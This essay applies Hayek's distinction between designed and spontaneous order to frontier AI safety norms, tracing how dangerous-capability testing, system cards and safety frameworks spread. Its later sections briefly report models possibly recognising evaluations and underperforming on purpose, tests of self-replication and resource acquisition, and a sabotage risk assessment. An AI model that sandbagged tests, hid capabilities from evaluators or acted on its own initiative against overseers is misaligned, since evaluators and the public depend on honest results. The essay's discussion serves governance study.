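# Hayek's cosmos and taxis and the making of AI safety norms

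## What did Hayek mean by cosmos and taxis?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was a Vienna-born economist and political philosopher who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1974. For much of his career he studied how the activities of large numbers of people fit together without anyone directing them. He distinguished two kinds of order and named them with words from classical Greek. A *taxis* is an order that someone arranges for a purpose, such as a firm or a government agency. A *cosmos*, or spontaneous order, forms without anyone arranging it, when many people follow rules and adjust to one another. His usual examples were language and the market.

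The distinction is relevant to the norms for how the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models should limit harm. These norms cover which tests to run, what to publish, how to release a model, and what safeguards to promise. Some came from a legislature or a committee, some from habits that spread between companies, and many from a mix of the two. Anyone who wants to change a norm has reason to care how it arose, because on Hayek's account the two kinds of order respond quite differently to attempts at control.

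Hayek explained the distinction most fully in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), an essay first published in 1964, and in the second chapter of *Rules and Order* (1973), which became the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982). He gave a shorter version in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968).

### Order as a matter of expectations

The word "order" usually suggests somebody giving orders, and Hayek wanted a definition without that suggestion. In the 1973 chapter he defined order as a state of affairs in which many elements are related so that someone who knows one part can form expectations about the rest that are correct, or at least "have a good chance of proving correct". A newcomer to a town who has bought bread in one shop knows roughly how to buy it in the next. Order among people is this kind of match between what each person expects of others and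 what those others do.

The definition treats order as a matter of fact and implies no praise. In 1968 Hayek remarked that people often dislike the social orders that fit it. Order also varies in degree, depending on how many relations among the elements people can predict and how confidently they can predict them. They may be able to predict a few with near certainty, or a great many with only fair confidence. Hayek thought the market was worth relying on even though it gives only a certain probability that things will turn out as people expect.

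Regular behaviour is not enough to produce order. If everyone followed a rule of attacking anyone they met, or of running away from them, behaviour would be perfectly regular but social life would be impossible. Hayek therefore asked which rules of individual conduct produce an overall order, and what kind of order they produce.

### Made orders and grown ones

People have long sorted things into those that owe their order to nature and those that owe it to human agreement. In much of his 1964 essay, Hayek objects that this division leaves out things that people produce without designing them, such as language. A language is the unforeseen result of things people did for other reasons, and Hayek thought that much of what we call culture arose in the same way. He said that social theory has a subject only because such things exist.

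Hayek thought that because made orders are easier to notice, people tend to credit every order with the features of a made one. He named three features of a made order, or taxis. It is fairly simple, since its complexity cannot exceed what its maker can survey. It is open to inspection, just as anyone can see how a general has drawn up an army (the Greeks used the word for an order of battle). And it serves, or once served, a purpose of its maker.

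A cosmos can form without anyone holding the whole of it in mind, so it can become more complex than any mind could master. It may also be invisible. The order of a market, for example, lies in relations such as that between a good's price and its cost of production, which an observer has to reconstruct by reasoning. Hayek called this kind of order abstract, and thought it important that it can persist while all its members, and even their number, change. A cosmos has no purpose of its own, because it had no maker to give it one, but the people within it can use it for many purposes, including conflicting ones.

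Hayek said explicitly that spontaneous orders are not necessarily complex, and they may also be visible. The distinction between cosmos and taxis depends on whether somebody arranged the order, so even a small, simple order can be a cosmos.

In practice, an order is often partly spontaneous and partly planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* argues that every social organisation, even a dictatorship, is to some degree the product of spontaneous processes, and that how far outcomes are unintended is a matter of degree. It still treats the two categories as worth keeping. A central plan aims at a particular end-state, including people's roles and rewards, whereas the government of a spontaneous order provides a stable framework of rules and leaves the results to the people within it.

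### Crystals and iron filings

Hayek used two examples from elementary science to show how much control anyone can have over a cosmos.

The first example is a crystal. Nobody can build one by placing atoms one at a time in a lattice, but a chemist can create the conditions in which the atoms will arrange themselves. The chemist then knows what kind of crystal to expect but, as Hayek noted, cannot determine where a given molecule will end up, or even the size and position of the individual crystals.

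In a familiar school experiment, someone scatters iron filings on a sheet of paper with a magnet underneath, and the filings link into chains along the magnet's lines of force. We can predict the general shape of the chains, but not which of the infinitely many possible lines they will settle along, because that depends, Hayek wrote, on the position, direction, weight and roughness of every filing and on the irregularities of the paper.

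We cannot predict where each filing will go because we do not know enough. The filings are all of one kind and obey known laws, so someone who knew every relevant fact and could do the calculation could predict each one's position. We know far less about a society, since people differ from one another and each responds to facts that others have not seen. An order can still form, because its members need to respond alike only in certain respects, or to keep their actions within a certain range. Hayek gave the example of complex chemical compounds, in which elements of different kinds, following partly different rules, still form a regular whole.

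Someone who can change the rules people follow can influence the general character of the resulting order, and can help bring about orders much larger than anyone could arrange piece by piece, but has less control over the details. A ruler who wants a particular person or group to occupy a particular place can simply give the instruction in a taxis, but in a cosmos can get that result only by interfering with the adjustments that produce the order.

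Hayek knew that the analogy with magnets fails in one respect. People, unlike iron filings, can revise some of the rules they follow, especially the rules of law, and a cosmos may even rest on rules that somebody designed.

Like the filings, though, people can follow a rule without knowing it. Hayek used "rule" to mean a regularity in conduct, so a rule exists if people act on it, even if no one could state it. Articulation, or putting a rule into words, tends to come later, when people need to teach the rule or have begun to disagree about what it requires. In the 1968 paper Hayek added that the written version is often an imperfect attempt to describe the practice behind it, and that people will not tolerate conclusions drawn from the wording alone that clash with rules they have not yet put into words.

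People also follow rules for different reasons. They follow some because they face similar circumstances. For example, most people who work for a living prefer a larger return to a smaller one. They follow others because they share a tradition. Despite his confidence in spontaneous order, Hayek thought a third group of rules had to be enforced, because each person would do better by ignoring them even though everyone's plans depend on general compliance.

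### Knowledge that nobody holds as a whole

Hayek's main reason for preferring a cosmos, despite how little control it allows, is about knowledge, and the best-known version of his argument concerns the economy. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts from the observation that the facts to which an economy has to adjust never exist in one place. They are scattered among separate people as bits of incomplete and often contradictory knowledge. Much of this is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. For example, a shipper knows which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine that stands idle.

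Hayek thought that much of what these people know would be lost if they reported it to a central office. To compile statistics, the office has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a good decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek illustrates the alternative with the market for tin. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and more expensive. The firms that use it need only notice the higher price and economise, without knowing which of the two happened. Some of them switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Hardly anyone involved knows what set it off. The result is roughly what a single mind with all the facts might have chosen, even though no one had all the facts.

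Hayek states the point more generally in his later works. The order in a taxis can take account only of what the organiser knows or can find out, whereas each member of a cosmos acts on their own knowledge, and the resulting order adapts to all of it without anyone having to pass it on to a centre.

Some readers take the argument further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, a central planner's difficulty goes beyond gathering or processing information. Even the most powerful computer imaginable could not find the right price in advance, because there is no fact about what a price should be until buyers and sellers have found out what they will accept.

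Hayek limited his argument for cosmos in two places. In 1945 he allowed that, for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command what there is to know, though this shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. In 1968 he wrote that a taxis is the more effective method when an organiser is using limited, known resources to serve a single hierarchy of ends. So the argument for leaving something to a cosmos is only as good as the claim that the relevant knowledge is dispersed, and people seem to have to establish this case by case.

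The argument has a further limit when applied to norms, because the tin example depends on prices and rules of conduct do not have prices. For rules, Hayek proposed selection instead. He argued that groups that happened to adopt rules that produced a more effective order tended to prevail over other groups, and their rules spread. Selection is presumably much slower than a change in the price of tin, and it requires several groups living by different rules.

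### Firms, and the two kinds of rule

Hayek thought that a society always contains both kinds of order, with organisations existing inside a wider cosmos. A firm is a taxis because its managers decide what it is for and assign people their tasks. Families, farms, associations and governments are organisations too. But nobody arranges how they all fit together. They adjust to one another, and the resulting order is a cosmos whose elements include both organisations and individuals. The same people can also form different kinds of order at different times. Hayek described a group that lives by custom in its daily routine but follows a chief when it hunts or fights.

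Hayek compared government's main task to that of a maintenance squad in a factory, which keeps the machinery working but does not decide what the factory produces. Government does this by enforcing rules on everyone. It usually provides services as well, and in that capacity he regarded it as one organisation among many.

Both kinds of order depend on rules, which is why people confuse them. An organisation needs rules as well as commands because its managers want staff to use knowledge that the managers themselves lack. They therefore lay down the task and some general methods, and leave the rest to the person doing the work. A rule of organisation tells people who hold a particular assignment how to carry it out. It presupposes that someone has made the assignment, it varies from one role to another, and people have to interpret it in light of the organisation's aims.

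General rules differ on each of these counts. A general rule serves no particular purpose of its maker and applies equally to an unknown number of people and cases. People apply it using their own knowledge and for their own ends. For example, the rule that drivers keep to one side of the road binds whoever is driving and leaves them to choose where to go. By contrast, a haulage firm's rule that night drivers must telephone the depot at two o'clock makes sense only for people the firm has put on the night shift, and only as part of delivering the firm's goods.

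Hayek also used Greek words for two kinds of rule. *Nomos* is a universal rule of just conduct, and *thesis* is a rule that applies only to particular people or serves the ends of rulers. He roughly matched *nomos* to private and criminal law, and *thesis* to constitutional and administrative law. One test he suggested is whether it makes sense to speak of carrying the rule out. An official can carry out an instruction and be finished with it, whereas drivers must keep to one side of the road for as long as they drive.

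The distinction between the two kinds of rule is less sharp than Hayek's terms make it sound. Rules of organisation can be fairly general, and Hayek admitted that they shade imperceptibly into commands. A rule's presence in a statute does not settle which kind it is either. Hayek thought legislatures spend most of their time on the organisation of government, but he accepted that a statute can have all the attributes of a general rule if its drafters model it on one. Classifying a rule requires looking at whom it binds and whether it directs them towards somebody's particular ends. The classification had practical consequences for Hayek because his case against isolated commands to the members of a cosmos rests on it.

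### Frontier models and the norms around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models that are trained on broad data, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the heavier duties fall on those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. California's legislators appear to have recognised that computation is only a rough proxy for capability, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update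 the definitions.

There are few developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of companies' safety practices, covered nine in its summer edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. (xAI is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.) Who is ahead depends on the measure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from late November, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet earlier that month Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had ranked first in the ranking site Arena's blind user votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The highest-placed Chinese model on Arena's front-end coding list, at number twelve, came from Moonshot,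 which the Institute's index did not cover.

Some writers find a cosmos in AI itself, as an essay at Econlib does when it counts artificial intelligence among the fields where spontaneous order operates, but the question here is about the norms that govern the models. A safety norm is any rule, written or not, that people expect frontier developers to follow in order to limit harm. There are four groups to consider:

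- **Testing.** Developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon.
- **Documentation.** With a new model a developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards.
- **Release.** These norms concern who gets access to a model, at what stage and in what form.
- **Safety frameworks.** A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will apply.

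In Hayek's terms, each frontier developer is a taxis. A safety framework that its managers write for their own staff is at first a rule of organisation, because it assigns people tasks in pursuit of the company's ends. No single body arranges the developers as a group. They compete for customers, read what their rivals publish and answer to several governments at once, and outsiders can come to expect all of them to follow a rule that one developer first wrote for itself.

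## Can a designed rule produce a spontaneous order?

When an AI developer writes a safety rule for its own staff and its rivals later copy it, the rule has an author, but nobody planned for it to become an industry norm. Asking whether such a norm is "designed or emergent" combines two questions. The first is whether someone made the rule deliberately or it grew out of what people were already doing. The second is whether someone arranges the order that forms when people follow the rule, or whether that order comes from many separate adjustments.

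### The origin of a rule and the character of an order

In his 1973 chapter on cosmos and taxis, Hayek distinguished the origin of rules from the spontaneity of the order they produce. He thought that social order first formed because people followed rules that no one had made and gradually learned to improve them. But he also thought it possible for a spontaneous order to rest on rules "which are entirely the result of deliberate design".

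Hayek's reason comes from his view of knowledge. The person who designs a rule does not know all the circumstances in which others will apply it, and the order depends on those circumstances as well as on the rule. Suppose a town council founds a weekly market and sets the opening hours, the size of a stall and the fee for a pitch. Within those rules, the traders and their customers use what they know to settle who sells what, at what price, and which traders lose out to competitors.

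In the societies Hayek had in mind, people have designed some of the rules of law, though never all of them, while most rules of morals and custom have developed without design.

Moroni (2026), in *Evolution of institutions and orders of actions in Hayek*, argues that Hayek and many of his followers failed to distinguish between a theory of how people's actions fall into an order and a theory of how institutions evolve. Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, had already drawn a similar distinction. Prices bring the plans of buyers and sellers into line, but Barry could see no equivalent mechanism that would produce the laws a market needs. A legal rule can survive for centuries without serving that purpose. His example was the British rule that Parliament is sovereign, which nobody designed and which he thought had done more than any other institution to undermine the rule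 of law in Britain. Even readers who disagree with him about Parliament can accept that the fact that a rule grew without design is not evidence that it produces a good order.

The same blurring turns up in writing about AI. *On the Limits of Design* (Mökander, 2021) uses Hayek's distinction to argue that there are limits to how far anyone can design AI for social good. The chapter matches cosmos with the natural and taxis with the man-made, which merges the question of whether the rules were designed with the question of whether the order was. Yet it advises designers to keep designing while leaving room for technology and society to adapt to each other. That advice seems to need both questions, since it recommends designing rules for an order that nobody will design.

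With the questions separated, there are four possible cases:

| Rule | Resulting order | Everyday example | AI norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Made | A hospital's written procedure for handing patients over to the night shift | One developer's safety framework, as its own staff carry it out |
| Made | Spontaneous | A town council's rules for a weekly market | A statute that places the same duties on every developer above a computing threshold |
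| Grown | Made | Old hunting customs in a party that a chief directs | A company's plan for releasing a model, which managers build around testing habits their engineers already have |
| Grown | Spontaneous | The grammar that speakers of a language follow | Publishing a system card with a new model, in so far as developers picked up the habit from one another |

The combination of grown rules and a made order is the least familiar. Hayek did not treat it as a separate case, but he did say that even the earliest chiefs who deliberately tried to keep order worked within rules they had not made.

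The classification of the AI norms in these rows is less certain than that of the everyday examples. The row for system cards, for instance, depends on whether developers really adopted them from one another, which is a historical question. A norm can also move to a different row over time. If a legislature turns a habit into a legal duty, the rule now has an author, although what companies do may hardly change.

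### How a practice becomes a law

Hayek described this kind of movement in the fourth chapter of *Rules and Order*, which begins with the claim that law is older than legislation. Long before anyone could state general rules, groups accepted only members who followed them. Some rules are still unstated, and Hayek doubted whether anyone has yet put all the rules of fair play into words.

Hayek thought that articulation, or putting a practice into words, began when people challenged a rule or quarrelled over it. A chief directing a hunt simply gave instructions. But a chief who told people how to behave in general might be told that there was no such rule, and would then have to state it to justify the demand. Similarly, when two people disagreed about what custom required, someone had to state the rule. In both cases, the speaker wanted others to agree that the rule already existed. The stated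 rule could still be new, because practice gives no clear answer in an unusual case and whoever states the rule has to supply one.

Judges later did this work as a profession. A common-law judge, as Hayek saw it, asks what the parties could reasonably have expected of each other, given the practices around them. The parties have already acted when they come to court, so the judge cannot direct them towards any goal and can only tell them which custom they ought to have known. Past cases help, but they do not include a general rule, so the judge has to work out which of their features mattered. Hayek concluded that law built on precedent is more abstract than law set down in a verbal code, which is the reverse of what many lawyers assume. Judges can add a new rule only if it fills a gap in the existing rules and fits with them.

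Deliberate legislation comes last in this account, partly to correct case law, whose development Hayek compared to a one-way street. Once judges have gone some distance in one direction, they often cannot turn back, even if they see that the results are bad, because people have relied on the earlier decisions and it would be unjust to judge their past dealings by a different rule. A legislature can announce a new rule in advance and apply it only to the future. It can also act faster when circumstances are wholly new, and can correct rules that one party to a relationship has shaped to suit itself.

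Hayek thought that the more fully the law enforced by rulers was put into words, the more rigid it tended to become. New rules grew up instead in the dealings of merchants and the customs of ports and fairs, where rulers had less control.

A written law can also obscure the older practice it records. According to Hayek, jurists created almost all of classical Roman civil law by gradually stating the prevailing ideas of justice. The emperor Justinian had the results codified only at the end, but later generations took his code for a model of law created by a ruler. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A reader who knew of a testing duty only from a statute would naturally credit it to the legislature, even if developers had been running the tests for years.

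Articulating a rule is not quite the same as writing it down. Hayek pointed out that people can pass on a fully worded rule by speech alone. A legal system with many written judgments may still contain rules that people follow but no one has yet stated.

How people enforce a rule is separate from where it came from. Hayek's account included rules that no court or police enforced. Merchants, and people bound by the rules of chivalry or hospitality, often shared rules without sharing a government, and upheld them through the pressure of opinion and by excluding anyone who broke them. Hayek thought calling such rules law was a question of convenience. In explaining an order, he thought, the feeling that one's fellows would not tolerate an act matters as much as a regular legal procedure. He also warned against confusing why a rule arose with why somebody later had to enforce it.

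Whether an AI norm carries a fine does not show whether it was designed or grew out of practice. A legislature can attach a fine to a rule that people already followed, and a committee can draft a voluntary code from scratch.

### Four questions to ask of a norm

Hayek's account suggests four questions that one can put to any AI safety norm.

1. *Who wrote it?* The answer may be a legislature, a standards committee, one company or nobody. It matters whom the author was writing for. A company that drafts a policy for its own staff has not thereby drafted a norm for its industry, even if the industry ends up with one.

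2. *Did people follow it before anyone wrote it down?* If they did, the text articulates a practice, and one can ask how well it captures it. If they did not, the text came first and any practice is a response to it. Dated records of what developers did are better evidence here than the account a text gives of itself, because its drafters may present an innovation as established practice. The early lawgivers did something close to this in good faith.

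3. *Is it general, or does it assign tasks?* A duty on any developer above a threshold to publish its test results leaves each company to decide how to test. An instruction that a particular institute must examine a particular model by Friday gives someone a job. Many real norms do some of each, and then it is worth separating the parts.

4. *Could its author foresee the result?* This is the hardest to answer, and the answer will be a matter of degree. The town council could foresee that there would be a market on Thursdays and little else about it. If the authors of an AI norm could have written down beforehand what each company would do in response, they were arranging an order, however general their wording. Authors who write for nine companies can presumably foresee more than authors who write for millions of drivers.

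The questions about authorship and earlier practice concern where the rule came from, while those about generality and foresight concern the order it produces. A rule may therefore have a known author and no earlier practice behind it, yet still be general and have effects that nobody could have predicted, as with the council's market.

### Does the answer depend on where the observer stands?

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur thinks the distinction between made and spontaneous orders fails when examined closely. In *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order* (2009), the lead essay of an online debate at Cato Unbound, he imagined a company that adopts a new policy for handling paperwork. Within the company, the policy is a made order because an executive devised and imposed it, but within the wider market it is one of many experiments of the kind that Hayek said allowed better rules to win out.

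Sandefur argued that the US Constitution is also both designed and spontaneous. The judge Richard Posner had described it as a written plan by experts, and the economist Donald Boudreaux had answered that the experts incorporated a common law that had evolved in England and the colonies. Sandefur agreed with both, arguing that an observer can reach either answer depending on how narrowly or widely they look. Hayek had written that the system of legal rules "as a whole" does not owe its structure to anyone's design. In his Cato Unbound essay, Sandefur replied that this claim depends entirely on the words "as a whole", since nobody ever constructs any order as a whole.

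The company in this example is in much the same position as a developer with a new safety framework. The example shows that one policy can play a part in two orders, but not that the character of either order depends on who is looking. An executive can impose the policy on the company's staff, but no one has that authority over the companies as a group. Similarly, a shop manager is the superior of the staff and the subordinate of the owner, and both are plain facts. Sandefur's argument does rule out calling a norm spontaneous without saying whose actions it orders. For AI norms, one has to specify whether the order is inside one developer or among the developers as a group.

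The legal scholar John Hasnas, replying in the same debate at Cato Unbound, proposed a test: a made order has a designated final decision maker, and a spontaneous order has none. Each frontier developer has someone with authority to decide what the company does, but no one has that authority over all the developers together. Legislation is harder to classify. Hasnas treats the state as a final decision maker, and regards its power to stop rules from evolving as what makes it a state. But a legislature can have the final say over a rule while having very little control over the order that results. For example, it decides which side of the road people drive on but not where they go. One therefore has to apply Hasnas's test separately to the rule and the order, and the results may differ.

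Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economic thought, began his reply in Cato Unbound, *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order*, by strengthening the case against Hayek. He pointed out that the early Hayek had himself talked of "planning" a system of general rules, and that the late Hayek had deliberately designed a model constitution. Caldwell answered the first point by distinguishing two kinds of planning. Someone can plan rules that apply equally to everybody and leave people to decide what to do within them, or can plan what each person is to do. Hayek objected to the second kind because it requires knowledge that no central body could have.

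Caldwell also separated proposing a rule from selecting one. Anyone can design and propose a rule, but whether it lasts depends on how it fares when people try it. The distinction helps a good deal with safety frameworks, which have identifiable authors but which other companies may copy, alter or ignore. It helps less when a single body selects the rule, as when a legislature takes one company's practice and requires it of the rest.

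Caldwell, writing at Cato Unbound, answers the charge that nobody can tell the two kinds of order apart by borrowing a line from Potter Stewart, the US Supreme Court justice who said of hard-core pornography that he knew it when he saw it. Paris gets fed although nobody plans it, and anyone can see that this is a spontaneous order. This test surely works for Paris, where millions of people are involved. It is not much use for a handful of companies that read one another's policies, where people looking at the same facts may well disagree about which kind of order they see.

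These replies leave part of Sandefur's criticism unanswered. He described an architect who must decide where to lay the paths on a new campus. A Hayekian friend advises waiting a year to see where the students walk. After that year, the friend advises waiting another, because there are new students who walk elsewhere. Hayek's theory supports watching what people do but provides no way to decide when to stop and lay the paths. Caldwell conceded a similar point, that Hayek allowed piecemeal changes to evolved rules but gave no criteria for when to make them. Legislators considering whether to codify a testing practice that developers are still revising face the same problem.

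### A stricter definition

The political theorist Gus diZerega accepts that spontaneous orders exist but thinks Hayek's followers use the term too loosely. The Econlib essay follows ordinary usage in listing language and the common law among the core examples, but diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, excludes both.

In diZerega's stricter sense, a spontaneous order forms when people pursue projects of their own choosing under explicit procedural rules that apply equally to all of them. Following those rules must generate a standardised signal of success or failure that everyone can use. Prices provide this signal in markets, votes in democracies, and impersonal standards of evidence such as measurement, prediction and experiment in science.

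Language has no such signal, and most of its rules are not explicit, since children learn grammar by hearing people talk. The common law also has no equivalent of prices or votes, and it fails another test because only judges take part in discovering it. For a long time it permitted slavery, so it could coerce people who had no standing to contribute to it. diZerega classes language and common law as complex adaptive systems, a wider category that includes ecosystems. In such systems, a pattern arises from the independent actions of many parts and persists even as all the parts change.

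This definition nearly reverses the usual association between "spontaneous" and "undesigned". If a spontaneous order needs explicit rules, somebody has to state them. diZerega argues that a market cannot define the property rights that people trade in it, and that democratic decisions have to define them. Deliberately made rules are therefore a normal part of a spontaneous order, and the council's market is a better example of one than English is.

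AI safety norms would have trouble meeting the stricter test. Developers adjust to one another, but they have no price or vote from which to learn whether a testing rule is preventing harm. Barry raised the same worry about law. Hayek's broader definition is still usable, since it requires only that no one arranged the order. But an order that is spontaneous in that sense may not correct its own mistakes. Anyone who expects a safety norm to improve by itself, as a market price would, should be able to name the signal that will correct it.

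### The case of constitutions

Critics have often accused Hayek of inconsistency about constitutions, the largest designed rules in his work. He held that institutions ought to grow spontaneously, but also that people must consciously design a constitution to secure a desirable social order. In *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, Servant (2018) argues from a close reading of the texts that these two claims complement each other.

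The difference between a rule and the order it produces suggests one way a designed rule could produce a spontaneous order. Hayek thought of a constitution mainly as a set of rules for organising government. Government is an organisation, so people can design it without designing the society around it. He remarked that the framers of the American Constitution would probably have been horrified at the idea that their work was meant to rank above the common law's rules of conduct. Caldwell admits, however, that Hayek's model constitution went well beyond the piecemeal reforms he normally found acceptable, and suggests that readers might take it as a thought experiment.

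A designed constitution also needs shared opinions and traditions that nobody can design. In *Hayek on spontaneous order and constitutional design*, Boykin reads Hayek as holding that the separation of powers will restrain government only where a society's evolved opinion about justice requires restraint. Hayek himself observed that the institutions by which Western countries tried to protect individual freedom had always proved inadequate in countries that lacked the traditions behind them. A legislature that copies another's AI statute may run into the same difficulty, because the statute may depend on habits of testing and disclosure that companies and officials elsewhere spent years building.

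## How did testing models for dangerous capabilities become standard practice?

Developers were already testing models for dangerous capabilities when researchers set out the general case for doing so. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than fifty outside specialists, in fields including biology and computer security, to look for harmful uses. It also gave early access to a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California. The team tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power and copy itself to new machines without help, and concluded that it could not. The same team ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude and later became an independent organisation, METR.

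*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published two months after GPT-4 came out, proposed that developers combine capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do harm. Developers would use the results to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it and how closely to guard it, and would keep policymakers informed. Several of its twenty-one authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and another, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center.

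The paper was partly articulation in Hayek's sense, since it put into words what a few people had begun to do. But it was also a proposal, because no developer had yet published a policy tying test results to decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, and Google DeepMind published its own the next spring. By May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 could present the company's pre-release tests as fulfilling commitments in its own policy.

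At first, no law required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2023 seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models before release. An executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act went further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. That requirement began to apply in August 2025, more than two years after the GPT-4 tests. The Act refers developers to the state of the art instead of listing specific tests, so what it requires depends a good deal on what testers already do.

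### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers begin an evaluation by choosing which threat to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic tests for much the same dangers. Developers come closer to agreement on this step than on any other, although each company decides for itself which threats get a formal threshold.

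Testers cannot let a model carry out a real attack to see whether it can, so they build tasks that stand in for one. In cybersecurity, a common task is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers give the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and hidden information to retrieve. Developers use some of the same tasks, because researchers publish test sets that anyone can run and specialist firms build exercises for their clients. Other tasks stay private, partly to keep the answers out of training data.

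The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, so a result is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do. For the same reason, they often remove the released product's safeguards. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The runs it investigated in 2026 each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Companies share the habit of removing safeguards, but each decides how much effort to put into drawing out performance.

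Developers then compare the results with a threshold, which they define in different ways. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. For automated AI research, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold, and noted that the model was not close to substituting for the company's own research scientists and engineers. It would be hard for a rival to adopt that kind of measure unchanged, because the rival employs different people.

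Test scores alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When OpenAI evaluated its Astra model in the summer of 2026, it combined the results with expert assessments and concluded only that it could not rule out Critical capability. In 2025, it had similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code, as High capability in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 a few weeks before that. The two companies wrote their thresholds separately, yet in these cases both treated an unclear result as a reason for more protection.

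The last step is to decide on safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, the High classification activated a set that OpenAI had already linked to that level. A developer may then ask an outside group to test whether the safeguards work, which is separate from testing what the model knows. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran one such check at OpenAI's invitation and reported the results in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It used a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90% with safeguards both inside and around the model.

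### Two developers and one risk

System cards are the main public record of these tests. In September 2026 OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both companies had reason to worry about cyberattacks but described the danger differently.

Anthropic called the new models the strongest at cyber tasks of any it had released, and found that they matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, which included ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. OpenAI mainly asked whether Astra met either of the two conditions for Critical capability.

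Comparison with an earlier model can rest fairly directly on scores, but a model can improve a great deal without becoming dangerous, or become dangerous after a small improvement. A fixed threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but somebody has to judge whether success in an exercise means success against a real, well-defended target. The two descriptions show that both companies thought the risk was growing, but not which company's model was more dangerous.

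Reports on biology have had similar problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from that spring with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It recommends greater transparency where reporting is still limited. A checklist like STREAM is a deliberate attempt to make practices that developed separately comparable, much as a trade might agree on common measures while its members keep selling different goods.

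Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It asked readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model could sometimes recognise when it was being evaluated. This is probably a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests, but a model that recognised a capability test could in principle do badly on purpose.

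### Institutes, software and outside testers

Governments deliberately designed some of this system. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at its national standards agency. Both test frontier models, in some cases before release, under agreements with the developers. Each is a taxis, with staff, a budget and assigned tasks. The people who set them up also came from the small circle that had worked on the early proposals. Jade Leung, one of Shevlane's co-authors, became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one.

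In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free program for writing and running evaluations, which may be its most widely usable product. Inspect makes it easier for one team to rerun another's test, but its users decide what to test and what score should worry them. It resembles the town council's rules for a market, since the institute designed the tool without arranging what others would do with it.

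METR has no official authority and depends on developers for access, but its work has widened from testing models to checking what companies conclude about them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own initiative, and the company published METR's independent review alongside an internal one. METR also tested Anthropic's September 2026 models, and the company described METR's findings as consistent with its own.

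When several developers use the same evaluator, its methods can spread from one company to the next without anyone ordering them to adopt a common standard. Its blind spots can spread too, so having only a few established evaluators is a weakness as well as a convenience.

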